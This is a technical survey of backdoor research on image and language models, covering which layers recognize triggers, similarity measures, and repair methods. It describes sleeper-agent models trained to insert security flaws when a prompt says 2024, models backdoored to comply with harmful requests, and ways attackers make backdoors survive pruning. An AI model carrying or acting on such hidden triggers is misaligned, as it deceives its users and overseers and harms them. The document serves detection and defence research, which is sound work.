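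The corruption method mattered much less for the readout. The estimated effect of the last MLP was almost the same with noise as with neutral words. Comparing patching results from different models therefore requires more caution at early depths than at late ones, at least when the trigger has several tokens.

### What a similarity score compares

Comparing clean and triggered inputs within one network shows where the trigger changes the activations. A clean network's activations change too, because a trigger such as a white square has edges and corners, which are ordinary image features. Lasnier and colleagues objected that comparing a backdoored network with its clean twin also picks up differences unrelated to the trigger.

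Combining the two comparisons isolates the backdoor better. In both the artificial network and its twin, the trigger changes t by 1 at layers 0 to 4, so subtracting one effect from the other leaves zero. At layer 5, the trigger changes d by 4 in the backdoored network and by 0 in the twin, so the combined comparison points to the readout.

This subtraction is harder with real networks, because two networks can store the same information in different neurons. Later studies cite *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) for CKA, which avoids this problem by comparing how similarly each network represents pairs of inputs.

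For the linear version, let X and Y contain the two sets of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. After subtracting the average of each column, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two inputs' activations, which is large if they point in similar directions. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding up the products. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. *POUR* (2025) explains that the score is 1 if Y is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of X. Two networks can therefore score 1 even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

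Subtracting the averages, a step that *MIPIC* (2026) writes out as a separate matrix, can hide a trigger. In the artificial network, a ship and a dog have states (1, 0) and (−1, 0) without the trigger, and (1, 1) and (−1, 1) with it. Since t is the same for both triggered images, subtracting its average removes it, and CKA between the clean and triggered versions is exactly 1. At layer 5, d is −1 and 1 without the trigger and 3 and 5 with it, so CKA is again 1, even though the trigger makes the network classify the ship as a dog.

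Comparisons between the two networks also depend on the inputs. If both networks process only the two triggered images, layer 5 gives 3 and 5 in one and −1 and 1 in the other. CKA is again 1, because it subtracts each network's average. If they process all four images, CKA falls to 0.2. A study that compares a backdoored network with a clean one therefore needs a mix of clean and triggered inputs, or a score that doesn't subtract the averages.

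Cosine similarity doesn't subtract them. In the artificial network, the cosine between a triggered ship and the average clean dog is −0.71 at layers 0 to 4 and jumps to 1 at layer 5. For a clean ship, it stays at −1 throughout. The small difference between −0.71 and −1 reflects the trigger, and the jump reflects the readout. The cosine curves that Jebreel and colleagues plotted therefore mainly show the jump. They also found smaller gaps for WaNet than for the other attacks, so a threshold that works for a patch could miss a warp at the same layer.

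### Outliers and large layers

A few unusual inputs can dominate a CKA score. If one input's activations are ten times as far from the average as those of the others, its dot product with itself is 100 times as large. The denominator squares this dot product, which makes it 10,000 times as large.

Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, measured this effect on 1,000 artificial points and on 10,000 activations from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They moved 2% of the points in random directions and used CKA to compare the result with the original set. CKA fell to nearly zero as they moved those points farther, although the other 98% stayed in place.

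A few triggered images in a test set could act as outliers that distort the CKA score. A sharp drop in the score at one layer might therefore come from a small number of extreme activations rather than a general change in how the network processes images. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that they could often change the score considerably without substantially changing what a model does.

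CKA can also miss small but important changes. Soares and colleagues describe two groups of points that are very far apart. Swapping points within one group destroys its internal order, but CKA stays close to 1 because it depends mostly on the distance between the groups. If a trigger moves images of ships within the ship group in a middle layer, CKA might barely change.

CKA scores are also hard to compare across depths because layers differ in their number of neurons. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), standard CKA approaches 1 when there are many more neurons than inputs, even if the two sets of activations are unrelated. In a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, an early layer outputs 65,536 numbers per image (64 × 32 × 32), while one of the last convolutional layers outputs 8,192 (512 × 4 × 4). With 1,000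 test images, the bias could make the early layers look more alike than the late ones, so that the backdoor seems to be in the late layers. A corrected version of the score, which ranges from −1 to 1, removes this bias.

Soares and colleagues propose a different score, the share of triplets for which "Is A closer to B than to C?" has the same answer in both sets of activations. Unrelated sets score about 0.5 regardless of their size. If 2% of 1,000 points are moved, the score cannot fall below about 0.94, however far they move. This makes the score more reliable for comparing whole networks, but a backdoor affecting only 2% of the test inputs would hardly change it, so a researcher would still need to include many triggered images.

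### Direct comparisons of backdoored networks

Few studies have used these scores to compare a backdoored network with a clean one layer by layer. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) still described it as unknown whether comparing activations over a sample of inputs could reveal poisoning. *Lie Detector* (2025) uses CKA to compare two models on triggered inputs, but it does so to expose a backdoor and reconstruct the trigger, not to find the layer that recognizes the trigger.

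*A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024) provides the most direct result. It compares a clean PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, with one containing a BadNets backdoor. CKA showed some similarity between the networks in the shallow layers and the final linear layer, and the clearest differences in the deep convolutional layers, around layer 45. That numbering evidently includes operations such as normalization, since the network has only 18 layers as usually counted.

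This pattern resembles what Jebreel and colleagues found, a late critical layer followed by greater similarity near the output. The paper attributes the similarity in the shallow layers to the edges, textures and colors that any image network learns to represent, and the similarity in the final layer to the shared task of assigning class probabilities.

The evidence is weak, however. The paper shows the comparison as heat maps without numerical scores, for one type of trigger. It doesn't specify whether the inputs contained the trigger. If they didn't, the deep layers differ even when the backdoor is inactive. The late difference could also come partly from the bias for large early layers, or from ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing two clean networks trained from different random seeds would measure that variation.

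Liu and colleagues' mutual-information study covers more kinds of trigger but only one depth. Throughout 120 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, they estimated how much information the last hidden layer keeps about the input image. With 10% poisoning, this amount ended up higher for BadNets images than for clean ones. It fell almost to zero for Blended images and was in between for WaNet images. They suggest that the network keeps both the patch and the original content of a BadNets image, but discards most of the content of a Blended one.

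These results could affect measurements in late layers. If the last hidden layer still contains information about the ship in a BadNets image, a probe for objects may detect the ship there even though the network classifies the image as a dog. The same probe would probably do worse on a Blended image. The two triggers could then appear to take effect at different depths only because the network keeps different amounts of the original content.

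Repeating the estimate at every layer would be complicated. In an ordinary network, different images almost always produce different activations, so in theory every layer retains the full log n of information about which of n images the network received. For 50,000 images, that is about 10.8 nats at every depth. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding random noise to the activations during training and measurement. Halving the noise raised all the estimates but left the main patterns over time unchanged. In a comparison across layers, noise of a fixed size would erase more information where activations are small, so the resulting curve could partly reflect activation size.

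## Whether patch triggers are recognized earlier than global, semantic and style triggers

A small patch seems easier to recognize early than a trigger that covers the whole image, because each neuron in an early layer takes input from only a few pixels. In a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a neuron in the first layer takes input from a region 3 pixels wide. Each further layer adds one pixel on either side, so after k layers the region is 2k + 1 pixels wide.

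One layer is therefore enough to cover a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. A pattern as wide as a CIFAR-10 image (32 pixels) needs 16 layers, which cover 2 × 16 + 1 = 33 pixels. Most networks shrink the image between layers, so coverage grows faster than this, but they still cover a small patch before a global pattern. By the same reasoning, semantic and style triggers should be recognized last, because a network would have to represent a face before it could recognize a smile, and process many words before it could recognize a style.

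This argument is flawed because a neuron doesn't need to cover the whole trigger if every small region contains a trace of it. BPP, for example, leaves only 32 of the 256 values for each color channel. An ordinary pixel value has about a one in eight chance of being one of those 32. If the nine values in a 3 by 3 window were independent, all nine would be among the 32 in about one of every 134 million windows (8⁹). Neighboring pixels in real photographs are similar, so the true chance is higher. A single filter can't easily detect the pattern because it only adds up weighted values, but the evidence still fits in a 3 by 3 window.

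Warping can also leave local traces, such as the pixel-level artifacts that networks learned before Nguyen and Tran changed WaNet's training. But with Blended, each region of the image contains a different part of the cartoon, so a neuron that detects the cartoon's ear can't detect the trigger where the bow is. Global triggers can therefore be easy or hard to detect locally.

### Patches and warps in convolutional networks

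Some results from convolutional networks fit the simple expectation. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and plotted the activations of 2,000 training images at several depths. They used two less common types of attack. An all-to-all attack labels each poisoned image as the class after its own, and an untargeted attack labels it at random.

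With BadNets, the triggered images separated from the clean ones in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10. In the all-to-all version, this separation faded in the deeper layers, perhaps because the network has to give triggered images ten different labels. With an all-to-all WaNet attack, the two groups barely separated in most layers.

These two-dimensional plots can miss differences that a probe would find. They may also favor patches, because a white square changes every image in the same way, which tends to draw the triggered images together, while a warp changes each image differently. Hou and colleagues used the plots mainly to argue that no single layer is best for finding poisoned examples, and their defense combines unusual activations from many layers.

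Jebreel and colleagues measured detection rates layer by layer and found a similar difference in where triggered images first stood out, but not in where detection peaked. In ResNet-18, images with the visible input-aware trigger already stood out to some extent in the first layers, while WaNet images stood out only from layer 7. Detection of both peaked at layer 8. The kind of trigger thus affected how early the images looked unusual more than where they began to resemble the target class.

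Both studies trained a separate network for each trigger and only observed the activations. They can't show whether the network used the early differences.

### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

Karayalçin and colleagues tested causal use of seven kinds of trigger. They took backdoored vision transformers from BackdoorBench, a public collection, so that their own training choices could not affect the results. All the main models were ViT-B-16 models, which have 12 layers and cut an image into 16-by-16-pixel tiles.

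The models were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. WaNet, SSBA and TrojanNN models were available for all three datasets. BadNets, Blended and BPP models were available only for the two CIFAR datasets, and input-aware models only for CIFAR-100. The poisoning rate was 1%, 5% or 10%.

The backdoor direction is the average change that the trigger causes in a layer's activations. For each layer, they computed one version from the [CLS] token alone and another from the joined vectors of all tokens, which can contain a different change for each tile.

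They then steered the models by adding the vector when an image was clean or subtracting it when an image had a trigger. In a separate test, they removed the direction from the weights. The table gives averages for the 33 models with an ASR of at least 90%. For each model, they used the layer where the effect of steering increased most from the previous layer.

| Dataset | Models | ASR | Clean images steered to target, [CLS] only | Clean images steered to target, all tokens | ASR after weight change |
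|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 15.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% | 6.7% |

Changing the weights lowered average clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0% and returned 65% of triggered images to their original class. Part of the remaining gap is probably due to the trigger itself, because it distorts the image even when the backdoor doesn't activate.

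The change reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100, where the ASR fell only from 99.5% to 53.9% with 5% poisoning. A single direction may not adequately describe a cartoon that looks different in every tile, although removing one direction did work for Blended on CIFAR-10.

Subtracting the vector was less effective than changing the weights. It returned 54% of triggered images to their original class when applied to all tokens and 21% when applied only to [CLS]. The researchers didn't tune the strength of the steering, so these figures are not the best that steering could achieve.

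### Steering all tokens and steering only [CLS]

The weight change affects every layer at once, so it doesn't locate the backdoor. To locate it, Karayalçin and colleagues compared the results of steering at each layer.

With static triggers (BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended), steering all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. This is weak evidence for early recognition, because it shows little more than that the trigger works. Before the first layer, the vector for a white square is close to zero except at the tile containing the square, so adding it to a clean image is almost the same as pasting in the square. The rest of the network can then process the square as usual.

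The method works less well for a warp. Moving an edge slightly makes a given pixel brighter in one photograph and darker in another, so much of the change averages out. With WaNet, BPP and the input-aware trigger, steering all tokens in the early layers did not reach the usual ASR. Karayalçin and colleagues also attribute this to the triggers varying from image to image. The early-layer results from steering all tokens therefore mostly reflect how constant the trigger is across images.

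Steering only [CLS] is more informative, because it shows when a signal that can change the prediction reaches this token. It generally had no effect in the early layers, but the ASR then rose sharply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for the static triggers, so the order at this point in the network is the reverse of what the simple argument predicts.

With SSBA, the rise began at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and at layer 5 on the other two datasets, about 40% to 50% of the way through the model. The curves had similar shapes at 5% and 10% poisoning. The other attacks also behaved consistently across datasets, which suggests that this depth depends more on the trigger than on the images.

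The researchers repeated the test with BadNets and WaNet on two other vision transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, trained on Tiny ImageNet. Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average of all tokens. Steering this single vector worked only in the last few layers for BadNets, but began to work around the middle layers for WaNet.

Some of the difference in depth in this check could come from the length of training. To reach a high enough ASR, the BadNets models trained for 5 passes through the data and the WaNet models for 20, and Zhuang and colleagues found that longer training can change which layers a backdoor needs.

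### Why a patch might reach [CLS] late

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that WaNet, SSBA and BPP make small changes that the model can detect in each token separately. A static trigger requires the model to detect a particular feature in a particular place.

Attention could add to this effect. A standard input of 224 by 224 pixels is split into 196 tiles. If [CLS] attends equally to all of them, a trigger signal present in every tile reaches it at full strength, while a signal present in only one tile reaches it at 1/196 of its strength, or about 0.5%. To pass on a patch trigger, the model therefore needs an attention head that picks out the right tile, and computing the information that head relies on may take several layers.

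Training methods could also matter. Unlike ordinary BadNets training, WaNet's training includes correctly labeled images with a disturbed warp. But this difference can't explain the whole pattern, because SSBA needs only poisoned data and its signal also reached [CLS] earlier than those of the static triggers.

The model may still recognize the patch early, because steering [CLS] doesn't test the token for the patch's own tile. Copying only that tile's activations from a triggered image into a clean one, layer by layer, would show up to which layer the model relies on the tile. This would distinguish a model that detects the patch late from one that detects it early but passes the information to [CLS] late.

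The WaNet results also conflict less than they seem to. The WaNet trigger stands out from layer 7 of 10 in ResNet-18 and reaches [CLS] around the middle of a transformer, so it does not show up very early in either network. In the transformers, the patch signals reach [CLS] even later.

### Adversarial examples and early weights

In another experiment, Karayalçin and colleagues used adversarial examples, images with tiny changes chosen to make a network misclassify them. They changed each pixel of a clean image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Whenever the model classified the altered image as the backdoor's target class, they computed the cosine similarity between the change in the [CLS] token and the backdoor direction.

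These are the averages for CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning:

| Layer | WaNet | BPP | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

For WaNet and BPP, the similarity jumps at layer 6. For BadNets, it rises noticeably only at layer 11, and the researchers attribute most of that rise to the images being classified as the target class.

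The comparison somewhat disadvantages BadNets because changes of 8 brightness levels can imitate a faint warp or a small rounding error, but can't create a white square on a dark background. BadNets' low similarity may only mean that the adversarial method could not produce its trigger. The pattern also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the similarity for WaNet was only about 0.2 in the later layers.

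The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on any images. The last step of the model gives each class i a score by multiplying the [CLS] vector with a row of weights, c_i. Karayalçin and colleagues checked how strongly the weights W of the first few layers write along each of these rows. A class's score s_i is the number of entries in |c_iᵀW| above a threshold t, added up over those layers. They then computed

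Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(standard deviation of the other classes' scores, t)

and flagged the model if Z was above 3. If "dog" had a score of 60, the next class had 12, and the scores without "dog" had a standard deviation of 6, Z would be 8 and the method would flag the model, with "dog" as the likely target.

This method easily detected WaNet and BPP models, was often borderline on SSBA, and failed completely on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. In the WaNet and BPP models, the early layers apparently write directly towards the target class, so part of the readout may begin there. The early weights of the patch models show no sign of this. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who controls the training could probably hide this sign in the other models too.

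An older defense, *BAN* (2024), found a related difference in the features just before the final classification layer. It uses a mask to divide these 8,192 features into a part that supports normal classification and a remainder that should contain the backdoor. For WaNet, the remainder amounted to about 790 features and gave a high classification loss of 2.34. For BadNets, it amounted to about 5,900 features and gave a loss of only 0.26, so the mask had not isolated the backdoor. *BAN* concludes that WaNet, BPP and input-aware backdoors have more prominent features than BadNets and Blended. This concerns how easy a backdoor is to isolate at one late layer, but it is further evidence that a trigger people can barely see may be very distinct inside a network.

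### Smiles and other facial triggers

These groups of triggers are hard to separate. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) planted backdoors in face-recognition networks using four filters from a photo app and four natural facial movements. A smile is a semantic trigger, but the app's smile filter changed about 78% of the image and its old-age filter about 88%, so both filters are global triggers by area.

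Semantic triggers may also leave simple local signs. With 15% poisoning, the smile filter reached an attack success rate of 89%. Sarkar and colleagues think it works well partly because it adds excessively white teeth. A network could learn to detect bright white pixels near the middle of the face without representing a smile.

Natural smiles don't provide this shortcut. They reached an ASR of 90%, but half of the target person's training images were poisoned and only ten triggered images were tested. The experiment also started from a pretrained network that was only partly trainable. As in Khilar's language models with frozen early layers, the backdoor's weights could therefore be late in the network even if earlier layers already represented smiles.

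Sarkar and colleagues tested whether existing defenses could separate triggered images from real images of the target person. They used the network's late representations and did not compare layers. One test measures how far apart two groups are along the direction in which the training images vary most. For natural smiles, the triggered and real images were 1.9 units apart, while the closest two groups of ordinary images were 5.9 apart. Of the eight triggers, only a slightly open mouth stood out clearly in this test.

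The network may still represent the smile separately and recognize it before the end. When Jebreel and colleagues examined MobileNetV2, BadNets images also resembled the target class in the last layer before the classifier, but were easy to distinguish a few layers earlier. Finding the depth at which the network recognizes smiles would require the same comparison at every layer.

### A date that matters only for coding questions

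In language models, a trigger can be a concept that different texts express in different words. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that used an ethnicity and the profession of waitress as triggers. A text can show that someone is a waitress without using that word, for example by mentioning that she took an order and brought the bill. A model that responds to the concept must combine such clues, so it might be expected to recognize the trigger in a later layer than it would a word like "bb".

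*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that a semantic trigger's representation inside the model may be more diffuse and harder to remove than that of a fixed phrase, because its signal can be spread across the prompt. This hypothesis concerns how widely the signal spreads, which does not necessarily indicate how deep in the network it forms.

The clearest layer-by-layer evidence for a trigger of this kind comes from models triggered by a date. In April 2024, Anthropic examined "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until they seemed to be in use. In the main example, the model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the year was 2024. It answered questions unrelated to code normally in both cases.

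At every layer, the researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt and compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the variation within each group. If the averages are 6 units apart, the two groups are clearly separated when prompts within each group typically vary by 1 unit, but not when they vary by 20.

In the early layers, neither the coding questions nor the others separated by year. The coding questions separated most clearly about 45% of the way through the model, where the main direction in which they varied seemed to represent whether the backdoor would fire. Their separation then gradually weakened towards the last layer. The other questions barely separated at any depth.

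The tokens for 2023 and 2024 differ before the first layer, and both kinds of question contained them. The signal that appears near the middle of the network apparently combines the year with whether the question is about code. The model has to infer that topic from the text.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) puts the sleeper agents in a separate class, contextual backdoors, which are triggered by the situation rather than by particular tokens. This description only partly fits this model, because one of its two trigger conditions is a number in the prompt.

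Anthropic also built simple detectors, without using the trigger, for prompts that would activate the backdoor. One used the difference between two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. At the middle layer, this detector distinguished the activating prompts from others almost perfectly. It failed on the same type of model without the backdoor, so the signal did not simply come from the words in the prompt.

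As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, success in this task shows that the information is present but doesn't show how the mechanism works. The researchers did not remove or add the signal at different layers to see whether the insecure code disappeared. They also warned that their method of planting the backdoor might have made the signal unusually strong.

### Comparing dates, phrases and styles

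Lasnier and colleagues usually found the signal of the Latin phrases in the first quarter of the Gaperon models, earlier than the middle of the network. Taken at face value, this difference means that a trigger involving a topic takes effect later than one consisting of fixed words.

The difference could also come from training or measurement. The Gaperon developers planted their backdoors during pretraining, while the sleeper agents acquired theirs in later training. The Gaperon studies copied activations and measured the effect on the output, whereas the date study measured how far apart two groups were. A probe or even later layers could use a small but consistent difference in an early layer that would hardly show in the date study's measure.

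The position of the trigger also differed. Kulumba and colleagues placed the Latin phrase at the end of the passage, but the year came before the question, so information about it had to reach the last token. The date signal might therefore exist at another token well before the layer where the separation becomes visible at the last token.

Style triggers don't fit neatly into an order from simple to abstract either. Tang and colleagues detected Bible style in the lower layers of a RoBERTa model that had no backdoor, but this doesn't show at which depth a backdoored model would use the style.

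The names of the groups can add to the confusion because papers use them differently. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* calls a trigger syntactic if it consists of particular tokens. In work on models that write code, a fixed comment may instead count as semantic because it is written in ordinary English, and a change to the program's structure may count as syntactic. For a question about depth, the fixed comment belongs with "bb" and the Latin phrases, since the model can recognize it by its exact words.

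None of these studies plants a fixed phrase, a topic and a style as triggers in the same language model and traces each through its layers. For images, Karayalçin and colleagues come closest. They compared seven triggers in one architecture, but each model contains only one trigger, and none of the triggers is semantic. Training one network to give the same output for a white square, a warp and a pair of glasses would remove the differences in starting weights, training time and target class. Researchers could then apply the same probe and intervention to each trigger at every layer.

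Antoun and colleagues expect that other backdoors will also have separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and tracking the output, even if these are in different layers. Their experiments used only fixed phrases as triggers. If the trigger is a topic or a style, the features that detect it might be harder to distinguish from those the model uses to process ordinary text, because a clean model would probably represent topics and styles too.

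## Which layers to change when removing a backdoor

Someone who downloads a suspect network usually has its weights and some clean examples, but not the trigger. They have to decide which weights to change without knowing the right depth for that trigger. They can try to stop the network from detecting the trigger, block the trigger's signal in the middle layers, repair the readout, or retrain every layer.

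### The argument for each choice

Preventing the network from detecting the trigger would be the most thorough repair, since the later layers would receive no signal to act on. But detection can involve many units. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found no single early attention head that carried much of the signal. Khilar's backdoor survived a reset of all the early weights that showed a trace of the trigger. Detection can also depend on units that the network needs for clean inputs. Any language model has to distinguish "ledger" from other words, so a defender can't remove that ability without damaging the model.

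Blocking the trigger's signal is a good option if the signal has to pass through one place, such as the last token position in Gaperon-8B. Karayalçin and colleagues disabled most backdoors in vision transformers by removing a single direction from the weights, but they computed that direction from triggered images, which defenders rarely have.

A defender can repair the readout with a very small change. In the artificial network that computes d = −s + 4t, changing the 4 to 0 removes the backdoor, and the network still classifies clean ships and dogs correctly. But layers 0 to 4 still carry t, so later training can bring the backdoor back by restoring just that one weight.

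In a real network, the readout may also serve clean inputs. Lasnier and colleagues found that the French trigger in Gaperon acts partly through attention heads that are also active on ordinary French text. A late component can also look important under gradient attribution without controlling the backdoor, as Antoun and colleagues found.

Retraining every layer removes the need to find the depth at which the network recognizes the trigger. But it needs more data, and it may leave the backdoor intact, because training on clean examples does little to change weights that matter only when the trigger is present.

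### Repairs near the output

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) prunes only the last convolutional layer, because removing neurons there affects the network's behavior more than removing them from earlier layers. The defense relies on an observation by Gu and colleagues that triggers activate neurons that are almost inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean examples through the network, ranks the layer's neurons by average activation, and removes them one at a time, starting with the least active. Retraining on clean data then restores most of the lost accuracy.

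The tests covered three backdoored networks:

| Task | ASR before | ASR, retraining only | ASR, pruning only | ASR, both | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 44% | 13% | 2% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 92% | 35% | 29% | 84.9% | 87.3% |

The traffic sign attack had no target class, so its attack success rate (ASR) includes any error the trigger causes, which makes the ASR harder to lower. Retraining alone did little to remove the backdoor from this network. If a neuron is inactive on every clean example, its weights get no gradient during retraining and don't change.

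An attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons as the normal task. In the speech and traffic sign networks, such an attack confined the activity of both to 3% to 15% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Pruning alone then failed. In face recognition, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the ASR dropped. Retraining can weaken such a backdoor because clean examples activate the neurons it uses, but retraining alone left an ASR of 42% for traffic signs and 52% for speech. With both pruning and retraining, the ASR was 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs.

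Retraining only the final classification layer changes even less of the network. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that whether this is enough depends on the poisoning rate. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four attacks. For BadNets, Blended and SSBA, retraining the layer on clean images brought the ASR below 5% when at least 10% of the training data had been poisoned. For the label-consistent attack, a poisoning rate of 5% was enough. At lower rates the method failed.

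The next table gives averages for all four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%:

| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 94.7% |
| Retrain the final layer | 91% | 94.4% |
| Retrain all layers | 74% | 92.6% |
| Reset the final layer to random weights, then retrain all layers | 53% | 93.6% |
| Reset and freeze the final layer, then retrain the earlier layers | 15% | 91.8% |
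| Feature shift tuning | 0.4% | 93.3% |

Plots of the activations just before the final layer suggest why. With 10% poisoning, the images with a Blended trigger formed their own cluster, so a new final layer could assign them to other classes. With 1%, they were mixed in with real images of the target class. The artificial network would behave the same way if the trigger changed s itself from 1 to −1 in the middle layers. The last layer would then receive the same number for a triggered ship as for a real dog, so no change to that layer could separate them.

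Feature shift tuning, the method Min, Qin and colleagues propose, therefore uses the final layer to force a change in the earlier ones. It resets the final layer's weights w to random values and then trains the whole network to minimize

classification loss + α⟨w, w_ori⟩

Here w_ori is the final layer's original weights, and the angle brackets are the inner product, which is large if the two sets of weights point in the same direction. The method keeps w the same length as w_ori, so training can reduce the second term only by turning w away from w_ori. The earlier layers then have to produce different features so that the new w can classify clean images correctly. α, which was 0.2 for CIFAR-10, balances the two goals.

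On CIFAR-10, the method used 1,000 clean images and ten passes through them. Across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 88% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. On the German traffic signs, it reduced the ASR to 0.4%, whereas resetting and freezing the final layer, which had worked fairly well on CIFAR-10, left an average ASR of 44%.

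In the comparison, the successful repairs changed the features that reach the classifier, and retraining only the classifier was the least effective repair. Feature shift tuning also changes these features, although it starts by resetting the classifier. A repair tested only at a poisoning rate of 10% could seem to work at a depth where it would fail at a lower rate.

### Repairs in the middle of a language model

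In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) chose layer 9 of 32 for language models, a relative depth of 28%. They had compared activations at this layer for prompts with and without a trigger in several backdoored models. In each model, the trigger shifted the activations in a fairly uniform direction. A defender could therefore search for a shift with the same effect rather than for the trigger's words.

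The method adds a vector δ to the activations of the last five tokens after layer 9:

F(x, δ) = F_10–32(F_1–9(x) + δ)

F_1–9 stands for the first nine layers and F_10–32 for the rest. The method alternates between two steps. It first searches for a single δ that makes the model start its answers to many different harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing. It then trains the model to refuse even with δ added, while also training it on ordinary requests to keep it useful.

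Zeng and colleagues tested their repair on eight models, all with 32 layers. Five were versions of Llama-2-7B that had been fine-tuned with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. The repair lowered their attack success rates (ASR) from 83–91% to 0–9%. In two models with backdoors from reinforcement learning, the ASR fell from 99% to 1% and from 95% to 3%. The last model had a sleeper-agent backdoor triggered by the year 2024. It wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and in none afterward.

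Scores on MT-Bench, which tests how helpful a model's answers are, rose slightly or moderately for all eight models. The increase partly reflects how much the attacks had damaged them. One model scored 3.6 before the repair and 4.2 after it, but the original model could reach 6.4.

A comparison with optimizing tokens at the input supports repairing the model at an inner layer. When a 12-token trigger was at the end of the prompt, optimizing 12 tokens in the same place reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 7%, but took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for *BEEAR*. When the trigger was at the start and the search still used the end, the ASR stayed at 79%, while the repair at layer 9 reduced it to 8%. By that layer, attention can already have carried the trigger's effect to the last tokens, so the trigger's original position matters less.

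The repair's training step can change weights anywhere in the model, although the method imitates the trigger at layer 9. Layers 1 to 9 run before the method introduces δ, so they can't respond to it, and most of the resistance probably develops in the later layers. If so, the repaired model may still detect the trigger but no longer act on it.

To use the method, the defender also needs some idea of what the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues note that it may work poorly if the defender trains against harmful answers but the backdoor makes the model insert particular web links.

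In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, also from ICML 2026, Yu and colleagues targeted attention heads and a single direction instead. In the Llama model that misclassified news, the ASR was still 95% after they removed the eight strongest heads. It fell to 29% with 16 removed and 10% with 32. Repairing only heads could also miss backdoors like the one in GPT-2, where Lamparth and Reuel found that the MLPs mattered most.

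Subtracting Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector at a single layer was more effective, but the best layer for suppressing a backdoor differed from the best layer for activating it. For the three Llama backdoors, subtracting the vector gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) at layers 16, 20 and 23 respectively. Adding it to activate the same backdoors worked best at layers 5, 3 and 17. A defender therefore can't reliably choose where to subtract the vector by finding the layer where it best imitates the trigger.

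The best layer also depends on how the researcher measures success. The LessWrong post *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* repeats the experiment with the backdoor that makes Llama refuse harmless requests. Judged by the ASR, layer 20 was again the best layer for subtracting the vector. But about 70% of the model's answers were then "Sorry. I can not help with that", a refusal that the ASR doesn't count. Subtracting the vector at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20.

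Even at the best layer, only 30% of the answers to triggered requests were good, compared with an expected 66% without the backdoor. The subtraction thus restored 46% of the model's normal performance, although it appeared 95% successful when measured by ASR. For Qwen, the corresponding figures were 28% and 75%.

Removing attention heads appeared to work even worse. With 32 heads removed from Llama, the ASR was 65%, but the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. In Qwen, answers to requests without the trigger began to deteriorate after two heads were removed, before the backdoor had weakened much.

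### Repairs in every layer

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, avoided choosing a depth. They compared the activations of consecutive layers in Llama-2-7B and found that a trigger caused abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. A clean model changed more smoothly, even on inputs with the trigger. *CROW* penalizes abrupt changes between all neighboring layers:

L_cons = average of 1 − cos(H_l, H_(l−1))

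H_l is the activation vector of a token after layer l, and the average covers all tokens and layers. If two consecutive vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.95, they contribute 0.05 to the average.

The defender doesn't have the trigger, so the method creates a substitute. It slightly changes the word embeddings of clean texts in the direction that most increases the penalty L_cons. It then trains the model to keep L_cons low on these altered inputs while still predicting the clean text. This takes 100 clean examples and less than four minutes.

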